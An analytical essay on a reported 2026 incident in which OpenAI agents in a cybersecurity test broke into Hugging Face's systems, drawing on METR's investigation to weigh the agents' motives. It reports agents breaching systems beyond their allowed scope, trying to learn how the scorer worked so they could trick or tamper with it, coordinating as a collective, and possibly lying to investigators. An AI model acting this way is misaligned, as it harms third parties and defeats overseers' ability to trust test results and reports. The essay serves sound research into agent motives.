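In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and the reasons they gave. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common stated reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks or access to shared resources.

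These reasons fit an instrumental motive well. The agents had found a way to cheat, and they mistakenly believed that the scorer would fail them if the cheating was obvious. Information about how the scorer worked could therefore have changed what they submitted, unlike the storm report in the first test. An agent that cared only about passing would have had a reason to want this information, even if it didn't dislike uncertainty.

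The evidence is less consistent with the idea that each agent was maximizing its own score. Some deliberately ended their own runs, giving up their chance to pass, to learn about the scorer on the others' behalf. An agent that wanted the group to succeed might do this, but so might one that valued the information for its own sake or had learned to go along with the others. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning as "We should obey collective."

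Testers could adapt the test with a trustworthy forecast by giving similar agents a full and believable account of how the scorer works and seeing whether they stop investigating it. Agents that wanted the information only to pass should lose interest once they had it, though they might still want to tamper with the scorer if that would help them pass. If they kept probing when it could no longer help them pass, some other motive would be more likely. The investigators' published findings cover what happened in July and don't include an experiment of this kind.

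An agent's stated reasons can also be wrong or incomplete, and the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to search the records for them. Mother Jones reports that the investigators didn't notice it lying but weren't confident they would have. The reasons it found are good evidence that many agents treated the attack as a means, but weaker evidence of what they ultimately wanted.

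Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI. In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR proposes longer investigations, which might take weeks or months, into how agents would act in other circumstances and whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehavior. Both kinds of evidence would help separate a motive that came from this test from one the agents would carry into other tasks.
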